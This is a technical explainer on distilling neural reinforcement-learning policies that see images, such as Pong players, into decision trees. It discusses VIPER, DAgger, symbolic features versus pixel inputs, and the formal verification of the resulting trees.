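# Distilling image-based policies into decision trees: why the trees need symbolic features, and what verifying them leaves open

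## What does it mean to turn a policy that sees images into a decision tree?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn it reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. When the observations are images from a camera or a screen, the policy is almost always a neural network with thousands to millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters what the network will do in a situation that never came up in training. Distilling the policy into a decision tree means training a far simpler model, a set of nested yes/no tests that ends in an action, to reproduce the network's decisions. Some researchers want the tree because people can read and edit it, and others because proving a mathematical property of a small tree takes much less computation than proving the same property of a network.

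### The control loop in Pong

The Atari game Pong is simple enough to use as a running example. The agent moves the right paddle, the computer moves the left one, and a ball bounces between them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the standard software version, the agent has six joystick actions (in effect up, down and stay) and receives a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each screen contains 100,800 numbers. The agent's reward is one point when the ball gets past the opponent and minus one point when it gets past the agent's own paddle.

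The screen is the observation. The state is the true situation in the game, which includes the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's speed and direction. A single screen does not fully determine the state because a still image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so agents usually receive a short stack of recent frames.

In each turn of the loop, the console draws a screen o from the game's current state s, and the policy picks an action, a = π(o). The rules of the game then turn the old state and the action into a new state, s′ = f(s, a), and the console draws again. The function f, called the dynamics, uses the state and not the screen. For example, a ball moves according to its velocity, and the pixels change as a result. Many papers leave out the observation and write π(s), which is harmless when the agent receives the state directly, but in a task with images it hides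 the step that produces o from s.

### Oracle, tree and program

Distillation fits a decision tree to imitate a trained network, called the oracle. It is basically supervised learning. A program plays the game, records each situation with the oracle's action in it, and fits a tree to these pairs. Most methods then have the tree play and collect more data, so that the training set also covers situations the tree reaches through its own mistakes.

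The tree can take a different input from the oracle. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced the widely used distillation method VIPER, uses a Pong oracle that takes the screen image as input and trains a tree that takes positions and velocities. This works because both inputs are available at every moment of play, so the tree can learn to produce the oracle's action from the positions and velocities. Named quantities of this kind, such as the ball's height, are called symbolic features.

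Fidelity is the share of situations in which the distilled policy chooses the oracle's action. It is a natural score but an incomplete one, because the choice of action matters more in some situations than in others. Almost any paddle movement works while the ball is on the far side of the screen, but only a few work in the last frames before it arrives. A tree can therefore agree with the oracle on most frames and still lose every rally, which is why papers also report the reward.

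As for the tree itself, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, give the usual definition: a decision tree splits the input space again and again, each time comparing one feature with a cutoff value, and each final piece, or leaf, stands for an action. Here is about the smallest tree that could play Pong at all, with heights measured from the bottom of the screen:

```
Is (ball height − paddle height) greater than 0?
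    yes → up
    no  → down
```

The tree has one test node and two leaves. It plays crudely because it chases the ball's current height, ignores the ball's speed and never holds still. Its test uses the difference between two features, so it is oblique, unlike the tests that Topin and colleagues describe. A tree is axis-aligned if each of its tests compares a single feature with a threshold.

An axis-aligned tree tests one feature at a time, so it can need many nodes to express a rule that compares two features. On a chart with the ball's height on one axis and the paddle's on the other, the rule "go up when the ball is higher" draws a diagonal line. Single-feature tests can draw only horizontal and vertical lines, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each step requires more nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic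 Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the decisions of a neural Pong player and found slanted boundaries like this one. They let their trees use oblique tests on the difference between two features. These differences stay easy to read because one is a distance and another, position now minus position a frame ago, is a speed. Trees of as few as 16 nodes then outscored the oracle at Pong, while the axis-aligned Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score. The two experiments used different oracles and different features, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the oblique tests.

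A programmatic policy is a policy written as a short program, either in a general language such as Python or in a restricted one built for the purpose. The restricted language in Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, has hardly any grammar: a program is either an action or a statement of the form "if this condition holds, take this action, else run this smaller program". One of their results plays cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it:

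```
if −0.16 − 0.31·(cart position) − 2.1·(cart velocity)
   − 6.6·(pole angle) − 2.3·(pole angular velocity) > 0:
    left
else:
    right
```

This single line of logic earns the maximum score of 500 and is also a three-node tree with an oblique test on four features. Any decision tree can be mechanically rewritten as nested if-else statements, and Kohler and colleagues do this to get Python code that an expert can edit. For proofs, loop-free programs like this one are nearly the same as trees.

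### Why a tree is easier to check

In an axis-aligned tree, each test on the path from the root to a leaf narrows the permitted range of one feature. At the leaf, every feature has a lower and an upper limit (possibly infinite), and together these limits describe a box in which the tree always takes the same action. The tree's complete behaviour is therefore a list of boxes, one per leaf, each with its action. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves and a 769-node tree has 385, and a computer can go through either list very quickly.

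Such a check can be simple. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024), trees control a building's heating by choosing temperature setpoints. One requirement is that whenever a room is outside the comfort range, the controller must try to bring it back. The checking algorithm works out each leaf's box, picks the leaves that can apply when the room is too hot or too cold, and checks their setpoints. The engineer overwrites any leaf that fails.

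Oblique tests give a leaf's region slanted sides, so it is no longer a box. The list stays just as short, and each region is still defined by linear inequalities, which standard solvers handle well.

No comparable list exists for a network. In the common design, each internal unit either passes its input along or outputs zero, and the network follows a different linear formula for each combination of units that are on and off. A hundred units allow up to 2^100 combinations, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Not all of them occur, but finding out which ones do is part of the problem. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that even the most basic question, whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output, is NP-hard, and that the worst-case running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially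 with the size of the network. Newer tools compute rough bounds on the outputs and split the region wherever a bound is too loose. They are much faster in practice, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

Bastani and colleagues measured this difference on five random Pong states by computing how far the input numbers can shift before the policy's action changes, a property called robustness. The 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex also located the limit only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The network received the same few symbolic features as the tree, so images don't explain the gap. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in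 *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that trees and networks are verified with very different software, which makes the times hard to compare. This is a fair objection to the exact ratio, but it doesn't change the underlying reason for the gap, which is the short list.

### Proving something about the whole loop

Robustness concerns one decision at a time. Whether the agent will ever miss the ball is a question about many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation in which the agent makes the next. Closed-loop verification answers questions of this second kind: it proves a property of controller and environment running together over time. It needs three inputs. One is the controller π. Another is a model of the dynamics f. The last is the property, usually a set of safe states that the system must never leave. For a controller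 that receives the state directly, a typical statement to prove is:

for every starting state s₀ in S₀ and every step t up to n, the state sₜ is safe, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

With an axis-aligned tree, the proof can proceed box by box. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the box of all allowed starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in a single leaf and has a single action. It then applies the dynamics for that action to each piece, encloses each result in a new box, checks whether any box extends outside the safe region, and repeats. Because the enclosing boxes are slightly too large, an "unsafe" result may occasionally be a false alarm, but a "safe" result is a proof.

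Bastani and colleagues did a proof of this general type, using a solver instead of the boxes, for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the paddle moves along the bottom. The state has five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. A state is unsafe if the ball is at the bottom and at least half a paddle length from the paddle's centre. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again from the new position. They wrote the tree, the dynamics and this property as one formula and had the solver search for a violation.

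The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle by one unit removed the fault, and the solver proved for each repair that the controller never loses. Each run took under five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others.

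Test games are a weak substitute for such a proof. König and colleagues took six cart-pole policies with near-maximal scores and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One was a tree that failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, too few for ordinary testing to reveal. Their work also shows that trees, though easier to verify than networks, can still be hard to verify. The boxes multiply as the tree keeps splitting them, and on cart-pole most runs of their method ended when the verifier ran out of memory. Networks are harder to begin with, and the problem also grows with the number of steps. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that a single formula covering T time steps has to contain T copies of the network, which can make the problem too hard for a solver.

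Of the three inputs, only the controller could conceivably be defined over images, while the dynamics and the property are defined over the state. "The ball is at the bottom and the paddle is elsewhere" is a simple condition on positions, and the motion of the ball is a simple formula in positions and velocities. A formula that predicted every pixel of the next screen would be far more complicated. For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the dynamics even over the state, so they proved only robustness there. They also defend their choice of symbolic features by arguing that most verification tasks require a model written over the symbolic state anyway. Marzari and colleagues list the dependence on known or well-approximated dynamics among the open problems of the whole field.

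### The size of the gap

A standard Atari network shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey values and takes the last four screens together as input, a total of 28,224 numbers. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues uses eight: the ball's two coordinates and two velocities, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes). The paper calls this a seven-dimensional state, though it lists eight quantities. A decision tree can test pixels, but the brightness of one pixel gives very little information about where the ball is. Bastani and colleagues instead extracted the eight numbers from the raw images before using the tree.

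A decision tree that acts on symbolic features needs a separate component to extract those features from the image. The accuracy of that component limits how well the tree can play, and a proof about the tree holds for the real system only to the extent that the extracted values match the true state. This dependence on feature extraction is the perception bottleneck.

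## How is a tree distilled from a network that sees images?

The simplest form of distillation, behaviour cloning, fits the tree to a recording of games that the oracle played. VIPER also trains the tree on games that the tree itself plays, a method taken from an older algorithm, DAgger. To this, Bastani and colleagues added the weighting of each stored situation by how much a wrong action there would reduce future reward.

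### How plain imitation drifts

A good oracle keeps its paddle near the path of the ball, so a recording of its games contains few frames with the paddle badly out of place. The tree eventually makes a small mistake that puts the paddle somewhere unusual. It has no examples of that situation, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the game moves further from the recorded games.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a student's mistakes can add to its total cost. Suppose a game lasts T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the student picks a different action from the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert visits. The student's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the student has a chance of about ε of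 making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and after that all the remaining steps, up to T of them, may go wrong. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add up to only 0.1. Some problems reach this quadratic growth, so a better proof can't remove it.

The same paper gives two video-game examples. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned to steer by imitating a human's laps on a track floating in space, using screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training on more laps did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the imitating controller kept getting Mario stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the data had no examples of getting free from right beside an obstacle.

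### DAgger lets the student play

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The expert plays the first round, and the algorithm fits a student to its actions. In each later round, the current student plays, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every situation the student reaches. The algorithm adds these situations and actions to the earlier data and fits the next student to all of it. After the last round, it returns the student that did best on validation.

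Each round on the kart track was one lap of about 1,000 frames. The controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. In the Mario game, it learned to get unstuck because the early students had produced many frames of Mario standing against a wall. The method suits distillation particularly well because a network can label thousands of situations in a short computation, while a human expert has to judge each one from a drive that someone else is steering.

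DAgger also has a better guarantee. The student's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε now measures errors in the situations that the students themselves reach, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover from any slip within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if a single slip can lose the rest of the game, and the bound then grows quadratically again.

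In a larger comparison from 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled neural experts into roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger again did better than behaviour cloning, both on classic control exercises such as cart-pole and on simulated walking robots.

### VIPER weights states by what a mistake costs

DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues noticed that a common type of oracle provides enough information to do better. Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the oracle plays from then on. The oracle's own expected reward from that state is V(s), which for an oracle that always picks the best-rated action is simply the highest of the Q-values. VIPER gives each state the weight

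w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

A state has a large weight if the worst action is much worse than the best one, and a weight near zero if all actions are about equally good. Bastani and colleagues call states with large weights "critical."

Here is an invented example with two kinds of Pong frame and two actions:

| | Ball far away | Ball about to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in the data | 90 | 10 |
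| Oracle's action | up | down |
| Q(s, up) | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| Q(s, down) | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Weight w(s) | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Frames × weight | 1.8 | 12 |

Suppose the tree may have only one leaf, so it must take the same action in every frame. If every frame counts equally, the tree outputs "up", which matches the network in 90 of the 100 frames. Its fidelity is 90%, but it loses 10 × 1.20 = 12 points of expected reward over these frames. VIPER instead draws a new training sample, selecting frames with probability proportional to their weights. The frames with the ball about to arrive now make up 12/13.8, or about 87%, of the sample, so the tree outputs "down". Its fidelity falls to 10%, but it loses only 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 points. A tree with one test could separate the two kinds of frame and lose nothing, so the weighting matters most when the tree is too small to match the network in every frame.

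Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which DAgger's plain count ranks two policies in the wrong order. The states form a chain. The oracle walks left and, just before the end, steps down to collect the largest reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle in every state it visits except the one where the oracle steps down, yet it earns nothing. Another large reward lies at the right-hand end, so a policy that always goes right earns nearly the maximum despite disagreeing with the oracle almost everywhere.

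The full algorithm is short:

```
data ← empty
player ← oracle
repeat N times:
    play M games with the current player
    label every state reached with the oracle's action
    add these pairs to data
    draw a sample from data in proportion to w(s)
    fit a tree to the sample; this tree is the next player
return the tree that performed best in validation
```

VIPER fits the tree with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree by choosing the best single test at each node in turn. CART needs no modification because the weights affect only how the training data is sampled.

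When the tree takes action a in state s, it loses V(s) − Q(s, a), and the sum of these losses over a game is exactly the reward that the tree gives up relative to the oracle. The algorithm can't weight states by this loss because it draws the sample before the tree exists. The formula therefore uses the loss from the worst action, which depends only on the state. The drawback is that, with three or more actions, a state can get a large weight because of one terrible action that no reasonable tree would choose, even if the likely mistake there is harmless.

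### What the theory guarantees

With the weighted loss, the student's total reward is guaranteed to fall short of the teacher's by at most about Tε. This bound can't be compared directly with uTε because its ε includes the weights, which account for the reward lost to a disastrous mistake, as u did before. The weighted loss gives a better guarantee when the student is accurate in the critical states, since ε is then small. DAgger's bound stays quadratic in T in games with such mistakes, however well the student handles those states.

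The theorem doesn't strictly apply to trees, either. Bastani and colleagues prove it for Q-DAgger, a general version of the method that requires a convex loss (one with no misleading local minima), and the loss for fitting a decision tree isn't convex. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with T², where T is the number of steps in a game. For a game of 100 steps, T² is 10,000, before counting the other factors. VIPER uses Q-DAgger's weighting and loop as a heuristic, so evidence that it works for trees has to come from experiments.

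A more recent paper, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), supports the idea that the reward lost through disagreements matters more than their number. Garrido-Merchán distilled networks into logic programs on a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate every quantity exactly. The usual worst-case bound on the difference in total reward between two policies is their rate of disagreement times 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000 R, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 R in total, so the bound is useless once they disagree more than 1% of the time. Adding up the reward actually lost at each disagreement instead made the bound tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

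### The Atari Pong experiment

The oracle for Atari Pong was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the stacked screens and outputs one Q-value per action. VIPER can get both V(s) and the lowest Q-value directly from these outputs. The DQN won every rally in 50 test games, for the maximum score of 21. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each and paired the oracle's action in every frame with the extracted ball and paddle quantities. The resulting 769-node tree also scored 21.

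To see what the weighting contributed, they ran plain DAgger as well, trained trees of different depths with each method, and recorded the smallest tree that reached a given score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (level with the opponent) | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Bastani and colleagues describe the difference as an order of magnitude. That is about right for the perfect players, but the ratio is only four at a score of 0 and reaches 27 at a score of 20. Both methods need many more nodes to win every rally than to lose just one; VIPER needs six times as many.

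Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, repeated the VIPER part with the same pretrained network and again got trees that scored 21. It is less certain that the weighting is what makes the trees small, since Kohler and colleagues (2024) found no such advantage over DAgger on standard Pong. In the 2025 comparison, though, the weighted method did best on average across a set of Atari games. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

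### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

For each leaf of the Atari tree with a different action from the current one, a small optimisation problem finds the smallest shift in the features that would move the state into that leaf's box. The robustness radius is the smallest of these shifts. At the five test states, the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The calculation took longer on the larger tree, with 36 to 40 seconds per state for DAgger's 7,967-node tree and under 3 seconds for VIPER's.

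The network that the verifier Reluplex took so much longer to check was separate from the oracle, and Bastani and colleagues trained it on the symbolic features. They did not measure the robustness of the oracle, a DQN that takes images, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation made the policy more or less robust.

The proof that a tree never loses covers only toy Pong, whose rules are simple enough to write down completely. The court is 30 units wide and 20 high, the ball bounces without friction or loss of speed, and its vertical speed always lies between 1 and 2. Even at the lowest vertical speed, the ball can travel down the court and back up within 40 steps, so the proof needs to cover only 40 steps. The rules and the 31-node tree are both piecewise linear, meaning that the states divide into regions and the next state is a linear function of the current one within each region.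 The solver Z3 can handle a formula of this kind directly.

Bastani and colleagues manually traced the failure near the edge of the screen to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Their alternative repair, lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9, changes the game rather than the controller.

The Atari tree has no such proof because no model of the real game's dynamics was available. The only evidence that it doesn't lose comes from test games, none of which it lost. The toy proof didn't involve images, because the toy controller receives the five state variables directly.

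### A weak oracle gives a weak tree

VIPER gets all its labels and weights from the oracle, so it depends heavily on the oracle's quality. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared VIPER with a method that trains trees directly on reward. VIPER often performed better when its DQN oracle had found a good policy, but it failed on two tasks where the oracle's policy was bad.

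A high-scoring oracle can also lack the property to be proved. Bastani and colleagues tried to verify that a cart-pole tree was stable, meaning that the system returns to its resting position after a small disturbance. The tree and its oracle both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They had to distil a new tree from a different oracle, a classical controller with a stability guarantee.

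A tree distilled from a good oracle can still perform poorly. Hu and colleagues applied VIPER to networks trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. The tree matched its oracle on cart-pole but scored 164 to the oracle's 283 on a lunar landing task, and 0.55 to its 0.97 on a task with a locked door. One possible reason is that PPO doesn't estimate Q-values. For such oracles, Bastani and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of each action's probability instead, but this measures how strongly the network prefers an action and only indirectly how much reward depends on the choice. Vasic and colleagues used a Q-learning oracle, and their best lunar landing tree scored about 215, compared with 191 for the oracle. A tree can occasionally beat its oracle, partly because the algorithm produces many trees and the experimenters keep the best.

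### When the oracle and the tree receive different inputs

An oracle that takes images as input can label training data for a tree that takes features, as in Atari Pong. The tree may be unable to reproduce the oracle's decisions if the features leave out information the oracle uses.

Let o be the stack of screens and φ(o) the features extracted from it. Suppose two stacks o₁ and o₂ have identical features, φ(o₁) = φ(o₂), but the oracle goes up for one and down for the other. The tree must take the same action for both, so it disagrees with the oracle on at least one, however large it is and however much data it gets. If such pairs come up with any regularity, the imitation error can't reach zero. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a general condition under which such pairs can't occur: once we know the student's observation, the rest of the teacher's observation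 must have no influence on the teacher's action.

According to *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), a key assumption of imitation methods is that the student observes at least as much as the teacher. A tree on extracted features generally violates this assumption, because extraction can discard information from the image but can't add any. The Pong features, for example, contain nothing about the opponent's paddle, which is visible on the screen. If the oracle aims its shots based on the opponent's position, the tree can't copy that. The tree's perfect score shows that it can beat this particular opponent without this information, but not that it plays the same way as the oracle.

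Missing information can do much more damage in other tasks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that an ideal student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student. In one of their examples, the student chooses between four doors. The first opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and the others give −2 each, and the good door changes from game to game. A teacher that knows the good door always opens it, so it never demonstrates the code. A student without that knowledge learns to pick among the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, although it could have got 1 by working out the code. A tree is deterministic and would always open the same one of the three, which is no better on average.

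DAgger doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) studied students that have to find a goal whose location only the teacher knows. When a student visits the same places in two games, the teacher's labels point towards a different goal in each, and the student learns to head for a random goal at every step. DAgger did worse there than plain behaviour cloning. VIPER's weighting can't supply the missing information either, because it only changes which of the conflicting labels a leaf outputs.

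A difference in inputs isn't always this harmful. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the student had only features computed from the screen. A student trained with DAgger still got Mario about 3,000 units through stages roughly 4,250 units long. The door and goal tasks are hard because the right action depends on a fact the student can't see. In Pong, by contrast, the ball's position and velocity and the position of the agent's paddle determine most of what the agent should do.

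To reduce the mismatch, Weihs and colleagues let the student imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's action, and train it on reward elsewhere. Mammadov and colleagues instead restrict the teacher during its own training to information that the student can also recover. For a tree, it is simpler to train the oracle on the same symbolic features that the tree will use. The two then receive identical inputs, so any remaining disagreement comes from the tree's limited size or its training data. This requires training a new oracle, whereas the Pong experiment could use an existing network trained on the screen.

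## Why not train the tree on the pixels themselves?

VIPER does not require symbolic features. CART could fit a tree to the 28,224 grey values in the Pong oracle's four screens, and the tree would then receive the same input as the oracle, with no separate component to find the ball. The obstacle is the tree's size, because a tree that tests one pixel at a time can need thousands of tests for a decision that takes one test on the ball's height.

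### One ball on a dark screen

Suppose the ball is one lit pixel on a dark screen of 84 by 84 pixels. The right action is "up" if the ball is in the top half and "down" if it is in the bottom half. A tree that receives the ball's height needs one test to choose the action.

A tree that receives pixels can only test whether a particular pixel is lit. If it is, the tree has found the ball and can act. If it isn't, the tree has ruled out one of 7,056 positions and has to go on. Now follow the path on which every tested pixel is dark. It ends in a leaf with a single action, and that action must be right for every position the path has not tested. The untested positions must therefore all lie in the same half, so the path must have tested every pixel of the other half, which is 42 × 84 = 3,528 tests. That many are also enough:

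```
Is pixel 1 of the top half lit?
    yes → up
    no  → Is pixel 2 of the top half lit?
              yes → up
              no  → ... and so on to pixel 3,528:
                        yes → up
                        no  → down
```

A much smaller tree would do little better than always going down, which is right for half of the 7,056 positions. With k tests, a tree can be right for at most 3,528 + k positions. A pixel tree with 384 tests, as many as in the 769-node Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues, would be right for at most 55% of positions, and reaching 90% would take at least 2,823 tests. CART would also have to learn each test separately, because a frame with the ball on one pixel contains no information about what to do when the ball is on the next.

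A larger ball takes fewer tests to find. If it measures 2 by 2 pixels, the tree can always find it by testing every second pixel in every second row. If either action is acceptable when the ball straddles the middle, 21 × 42 = 882 tests are enough. Any tree needs at least that many, because the top half divides into 882 separate blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and the ball could fill any one of them.

The task is even harder when the paddle moves. Suppose the ball and the paddle are one pixel each, the paddle has its own column, and the right action is "up" whenever the ball is higher than the paddle. The paddle can be at any height, so the tree can no longer choose the action by searching only one half of the screen. An efficient tree scans down from the top row until it finds either the ball or the paddle, which takes about 7,000 tests. With the two heights as features, one oblique test on their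 difference is enough.

Working out the ball's velocity from pixels requires a second frame. Even if the ball can only move one row straight up or down between frames, a tree needs more than 10,000 pixel tests to determine which way it moved, because the tree has to locate the ball before it can compare the frames. A tree that receives the vertical velocity as an input can determine the direction with one test.

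In *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, Custode and Iacca (2022) evolved trees on coordinates extracted from the screen instead of on pixels. Their Pong tree has three tests.

### A single test can weigh every pixel

These counts assume that each test uses one pixel. An oblique test can use a weighted sum of all 7,056, and one such test solves the first example. Give every pixel in the top half a weight of +1 and every pixel in the bottom half a weight of −1. The sum is +1 when the ball is in the top half and −1 when it is in the bottom half. If each pixel's weight is instead its row number, counted from the bottom, the sum is

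Σ (row of pixel) × (brightness of pixel) = height of the ball.

The weights act as a perception module simple enough to fit inside a tree node. The counting argument therefore applies only to axis-aligned trees on pixels, and the case against oblique trees needs a different argument.

The sum equals the ball's height only because nothing else on the screen is lit. Each weight belongs to a place on the screen, and a lit pixel adds that weight whatever object it is part of. A paddle eight pixels tall adds eight times the average height of its pixels, so moving it by ten rows changes the sum by 80, about as much as moving the ball from the bottom of the screen to the top. In Pong, each paddle stays in its own column, so an engineer could fix this by setting the weights there by hand. Negative weights could even subtract the paddle's height from the ball's. No choice of weights can separate Ms.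 Pac-Man from the ghosts in this way, because they move through the same corridors.

Changing backgrounds are worse. With the +1 and −1 weights, the ball changes the sum by 1. If the top half of the screen brightens by just 1% of the ball's brightness, its 3,528 pixels together add about 35. Flicker also causes errors, because old consoles often drew an object only in every other frame. When the ball is missing, the sum is 0, so a tree that outputs "up" only for positive sums outputs "down", as if the ball were in the bottom half.

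More tests and more training data can correct for some of this, but the weights then have to fit the background and the other objects as well as the ball. In the toy case, a picture of the weights has a bright top half and a dark bottom half, so the test is easy to understand. A learned test on four stacked frames has 28,224 weights, and a picture of them may show no recognisable object. A solver can still handle this test, but it is an inequality about brightness, with no simple translation into a condition on the ball's position.

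### Trees trained on whole screens

Soft decision trees have a test of this kind at every node. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, describe how they work. Node i receives the whole input x and takes the right-hand branch with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where wᵢ contains one weight per input, bᵢ is a constant, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. Small changes in the weights change the output smoothly, so gradient descent can train all the nodes together, as it does in a neural network. In an experiment that Dahlin and colleagues recount, soft trees learned to recognise handwritten digits from a network's outputs. They generalised better than trees trained directly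 on the data, but did not match the network.

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled soft trees from a network that plays Super Mario and inspected the weights at each node to see which inputs led to which actions. Dahlin and colleagues cite this work as a case in which the trees performed worse than the expert. The result is weak evidence about training on pixels, because the Mario software can supply a description of the scene instead of the screen image. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), which uses the same benchmark, the agent receives a 10 by 10 grid centred on Mario, with a number in each cell for the type of object there. This input has only 100 entries, and its objects are already identified.

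Verifying a soft tree would normally require hardening it, which means replacing each probability with a yes/no test. Custode and Iacca report that an earlier method, which trained soft trees by reinforcement learning, lost a significant part of its performance when the trees were hardened.

A cleaner test of trees on pixels uses the game Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) shrank each screen to 80 by 80 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and gave the trees the same four consecutive images as the oracle. Their linear model U-tree tests single pixels, like an ordinary axis-aligned tree, but each leaf estimates an action's Q-value with a linear formula over all the inputs. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

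| Model | Training data | Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | | | 123.4 |
| Linear model U-tree | trained oracle's play | under 230 | 103.3 |
| Linear model U-tree | oracle's training history | 579 | 97.6 |
| CART | oracle's training history | 700 | 79.1 |
| M5, formulas in the leaves | oracle's training history | 413 | 78.3 |
| M5, constants in the leaves | oracle's training history | 226 | 42.1 |

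With pixels as input, the best U-tree kept 84% of the oracle's reward and the CART tree 64%. On cart-pole, where the input is four named quantities, the best U-tree also kept 84% and CART kept 57%, so the pixels alone don't seem to explain the shortfall. Some of the loss comes from the data. The oracle's training history contains many poor actions from its early games, and according to Liu and colleagues (2018), the batch methods, CART and M5, fitted these as closely as the good ones. M5 with formulas matched the recorded Q-values most accurately but played worse than either U-tree.

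In Flappy Bird, using pixels increased the trees' size and the memory and time needed to train them more than it reduced their scores. A U-tree leaf for cart-pole contains a formula with four weights and a constant. A leaf for Flappy Bird has a weight for every pixel, at least 6,400 in total, so even the smallest U-tree contains well over a million numbers. A machine with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only 20,000 recorded steps, and another tree-growing method took 29 minutes to process ten steps.

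Flappy Bird is also an easy case. The bird stays at the same horizontal position, so a tree has to search only a narrow strip to find it, and converting the images to black and white removes most of the variation in the background. Liu and colleagues (2018) marked the pixels with the most influence on the tree and found them mainly where the bird usually is. Most of the tests located the bird and the pipes in the most recent image, and the tests on the other three images added information about position and velocity. As in the toy example, the tree used its tests to find objects, but it had far fewer places to search.

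### Programs evolved on whole screens

Some short programs play Atari games directly from the screen. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) used Cartesian genetic programming, which represents a program as a set of connected functions and improves it by random changes and selection. Their functions operate on whole matrices and include standard image-processing steps. The programs were relatively small and took less training, and many were competitive with the best methods of the time. Kelly and Heywood also evolved players that work from the Atari screen, using tangled program graphs, which link many small programs into one player.

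These results show that a policy can be small even if it receives images. They don't contradict the counting argument, because a function that operates on a whole matrix can combine thousands of pixels in one step, as the row-weighted sum does. Filtering an image and finding its brightest point are parts of a perception module, and a program with functions for them can do each in a single instruction.

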